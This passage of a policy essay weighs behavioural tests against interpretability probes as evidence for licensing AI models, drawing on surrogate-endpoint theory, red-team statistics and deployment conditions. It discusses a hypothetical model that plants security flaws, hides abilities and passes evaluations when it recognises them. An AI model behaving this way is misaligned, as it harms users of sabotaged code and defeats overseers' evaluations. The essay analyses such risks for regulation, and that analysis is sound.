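In the analogy, the treatment is a change in how a developer trains a model, the surrogate is a probe's score, and the true outcome is harm after release. Prentice's equation would require two models with the same score to be equally likely to cause harm, however their developers had trained them. Training a model to pass the probe could break this condition. As with the heart drugs, the measurement might improve while the outcome stayed the same or got worse.

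Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, write that a treatment's effects on a surrogate must reliably predict its effects on the clinical outcome. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this idea to AI products, asking when a company can release a change based on better offline test results, without first running an experiment on its users. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's conditions are not enough to justify this. Suppose higher test scores go with happier users for half of all changes and with unhappier users for the other half. Prentice's conditions could hold for every change, yet the company could not tell from a higher score whether its next change would help.

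The company therefore needs a record of many comparable changes for which it measured both the scores and the effect on users. Schultzberg simulated a release rule that aimed to keep the share of releases with no benefit below 5 per cent. With 200 past changes in each simulated record, the average share was 3 per cent, but 13 per cent of the records produced a rule that missed the target. With 100 past changes in each, that figure rose to 20 per cent.

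Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 experiments with headlines from the website Upworthy. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in this rating explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the effect on clicks, so the rule would have required a real experiment for every headline. This isn't surprising, since clear headlines are not necessarily tempting, but it shows that a precise measurement can be almost useless as a surrogate.

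To validate a probe in the same way, researchers would have to:

1. Fix the probe, its threshold and the safety claim in advance.
2. Collect many pairs of models that differ by one change in training, and find out how each model behaves in real use.
3. Check that changes in the probe's score predict changes in behaviour, including in models whose developers were trying to pass.
4. Keep testing a random sample of the models that pass, even after regulators start to rely on the probe.

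Schultzberg explains that the random sample matters because a company that releases changes based on their scores alone stops running the experiments it needs to check whether the scores still predict anything. A regulator that replaced tests with a probe would have the same problem, so it would have to keep some tests to know whether it could safely drop the others.

Researchers could do all this for a property such as refusing dangerous requests, where they can see whether a model refused. They can't yet do it for hidden objectives that develop by accident. They could use the planted objectives from auditing games instead, but, as with CAST's patients, a result from one group may not apply to another.

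### Five claims a regulator might check

How much inspection could replace depends on the claim.

| Claim | What behaviour can show | What internals can show | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a certain ability | The ability itself, when the model succeeds | Signs that the model is holding back | How much more it could do with methods nobody has tried |
| Its error rate is below a limit | A limit for inputs like those tested | Which details of an input it relies on | The rate in uses nobody has foreseen |
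| It does not use a protected trait | Whether changing the trait changes its decision | Whether it infers the trait from other details and acts on it | Which indirect influences the law should forbid |
| It has no hidden objective | An objective it acts on during a test | An objective whose traces auditors can recognise | That no objective remains |
| Its deployment is safe | How it performs in the settings tried | Reasons to expect certain failures | Whether people will notice and correct its failures |

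Seth and Sankarapu's simpler table rates internal evidence as needed only to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. This is a sensible starting point, but some entries are too simple.

**Capabilities.** Seth and Sankarapu's table covers showing that a model has a capability but not showing that it lacks one, and a regulator worried about weapons cares more about the latter. Elsewhere, they list limits on catastrophic capabilities among the claims that behavioural tests cannot support.

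*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to weigh a failed attempt to make a model do something dangerous. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 per cent of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Testers can estimate the success rate against dangerous models by trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result of this test.

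That estimate will be too high if the new model hides its ability and the reference model did not. Inspecting internals could help, even though Seth and Sankarapu consider it unnecessary for showing that a capability is present. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the probes could not have replaced further training, but the auditors could have used the probes' high scores for Cedar to decide which model to train first.

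**Error rates.** Kaur asks how many error-free trials it takes to favour a lower error rate over one twice as high, a question related to the 3/*n* bound. To shift the odds tenfold in favour of 1 error in 200 over 1 in 100, a tester needs 458 error-free trials. For 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 46,000. So behavioural evidence is sufficient for common errors but can become impractical to collect for rare ones.

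Many tests also provide less evidence than their size suggests, because they include several versions of the same question. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent ones, because they come in groups of 25 similar prompts and the answers are modestly correlated.

Inspection can't replace trials that were never run, but it might help a tester choose better ones. If an auditor found that a talking toy's refusals depended on the word "help", a tester could try dangerous requests without that word. Any failures would be behavioural evidence, even though the idea for the test came from inspection.

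**Protected traits.** Seth and Sankarapu's entry concerns bounds on bias, but the claim that a model does not use a protected trait is about what causes its decisions. Suppose a tester changes the name on a job application from John to Mary, and the model's rating stays the same. The model might still rate women lower if it infers the applicant's sex from another detail, such as a girls' school.

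An auditor could use a probe to find out whether the model has inferred the applicant's sex, and activation patching to test whether that inference affects the rating. So internals may be more useful for this claim than Seth and Sankarapu's table suggests. But a tester who thought of the school could change that too and see the effect on the rating directly. Neither method can settle whether the law should let an employer use something that correlates with sex, such as a career break.

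Applicants may also need a meaningful way to challenge a decision, which neither inspection nor testing provides. Konrad and colleagues point out that New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit need not give rejected applicants this recourse. American credit law does more for individuals by requiring lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

**Hidden objectives.** Seth and Sankarapu rate internal evidence as "needed" for detecting hidden objectives, but behavioural tools sometimes find them too, and in AuditBench these were the most effective tools. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without using internals.

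*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that fully establishing a model's alignment requires interpretability, since alignment concerns what the model optimises for. Even if that is true, interpretability may not be sufficient to establish alignment.

The claim that a model is not deceptive can also mean more than one thing. If testers know what a model did, they can measure how often it reports its actions falsely, and behavioural tests can bound that rate like any other error rate. The claim that a model would never deceive anyone is much closer to the claim that it has no hidden objective.

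### How much could inspection add?

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator receives 10,000 models, and 100 of them have a hidden objective. Those 100 pass behavioural tests 90 per cent of the time and inspection 30 per cent of the time. The other 9,900 always pass the tests and pass inspection 95 per cent of the time.

| Evidence | Models with a hidden objective that pass | Other models that pass | Chance that a model that passes has a hidden objective |
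|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 90 | 9,900 | 0.90% |
| Inspection alone | 30 | 9,405 | 0.32% |
| Both, with independent errors | 27 | 9,405 | 0.29% |
| Both, if every bad model that passes inspection also passes the tests | 30 | 9,405 | 0.32% |

Passing the tests barely changes the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model has a hidden objective, because nearly every model passes. Passing inspection cuts that estimate by about two thirds. Adding the tests to inspection makes little difference, so on these numbers the regulator could drop them for this one claim. It would still need tests to find out whether the models write good code.

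Inspection would also fail 495 models that have no hidden objective, along with 70 that do. Since only about 12 per cent of the failed models would have a hidden objective, a failure would be a reason to investigate but not to refuse a licence.

Whether a 0.3 per cent risk is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If it is *L* times as bad, Kaur's rule is that the regulator should release a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1/*L*. If *L* is 200, the cut-off is 0.5 per cent, so the regulator should release a model that passes inspection but not one that has passed only the tests. If *L* is 1,000, the cut-off is 0.1 per cent, and the regulator should not release even a model that passes both.

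The two methods' errors may not be independent. B, the model that plants security flaws, might pass both whenever it recognises that it is being evaluated. This hardly matters in the table, because the tests there are too weak to add much, but it matters more when the tests are good. Suppose models with a hidden objective pass the tests only 30 per cent of the time, the same rate as for inspection. If the errors are independent, 9 of the 100 pass both, and the chance that a passing model has a hidden objective is about 0.10 per cent. If the same 30 models pass both, the chance is 0.32 per cent.

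Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy when it detects a test, and everything the testers observe depends on that strategy, combining sources of evidence cannot reveal more than the strategy does. Inspection might avoid this limit if it could detect the model's decision to hide something, because the model would not have chosen to show that evidence.

The least certain number in the example is inspection's 30 per cent miss rate. If inspection missed 90 per cent of hidden objectives that arose by accident, a model that passed it would still have a 0.95 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, slightly higher than if it had passed the tests instead. A regulator can't tell which miss rate is closer to the truth until researchers have validated the method on models whose hidden objectives arose by accident.

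### Licensing a surgeon without a theory of her mind

Konrad and colleagues think that a regulator should decide whether a deployment is safe without waiting for an explanation of the model. A surgeon gets her licence by passing examinations and practising under supervision, and nobody has to explain how she thinks. Afterwards, hospitals monitor her results, patients can sue her, and a professional body can take away her licence. Konrad and colleagues compare the institutions that control surgeons and AI systems, and do not claim that a model thinks like a surgeon.

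Critics use the name "open-box fallacy" for the view that evidence about a model's mechanisms should decide whether anyone may deploy it. They argue that such evidence is unnecessary when people can check the model's outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the model or answers for its mistakes. They would license particular uses of a model rather than the model in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one task beyond the AI's abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it.

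Konrad and colleagues set six conditions for a deployment:

- **Scope:** the permission covers a defined use.
- **Independent checks:** someone other than the developer can verify the evidence.
- **Monitoring:** someone watches for failures and changes after release.
- **Accountability:** a named person or organisation is responsible.
- **Contestability:** people affected by a decision can get reasons and appeal.
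- **Revocation:** rules set in advance say when to restrict or withdraw the system.

A deployment *d* scores *v*<sub>i</sub>(*d*) = 1 if it meets condition *i* and 0 if it does not. Its overall score is the lowest of these, VC<sub>min</sub>(*d*) = min<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>i</sub>(*d*), so an excellent explanation of a model's internals could not make up for a lack of monitoring.

This is a demanding standard. Konrad and colleagues rated the existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and found every field weak on at least one condition. Medicine is weak on monitoring. A review of 692 AI medical devices found that the documents of only 62 included a plan for a forward-looking study after release. An individual hospital could do better than the rules require, but few deployments would meet the standard today.

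Konrad and colleagues object to making inspection the decisive test for every deployment, but they also make an exception that matters for B. They accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that it is necessary wherever nothing else gives a reliable signal.

Seth and Sankarapu answer a similar argument about aircraft and medical devices. They say regulation works there partly because engineers know comparatively well how the products fail, and because physics or chemistry limits what the products can do. Their reply also applies to surgeons, though they do not discuss them. Hospitals have long experience of surgeons' mistakes and know roughly what to watch for. A surgeon can also treat only one patient at a time, while thousands of copies of B could plant the same flaw on the same day.

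Monitoring and revocation are also less useful when the first failure does lasting damage. If B's customers install sabotaged code in a hospital or a power station, withdrawing B's licence will not undo the harm. For uses like these, the regulator needs evidence about B's objective before release, and neither testing nor inspection can yet provide enough.

But the regulator can also choose a use in which the objective matters less. It might allow B to write only small programs that a separate proof checker can verify against a full specification, and forbid customers from running anything the checker rejects. B could still have its hidden objective but would have much less opportunity to act on it. Safety would then depend mainly on the checker and the quality of the specification, and the regulator could test both without knowing B's objective.
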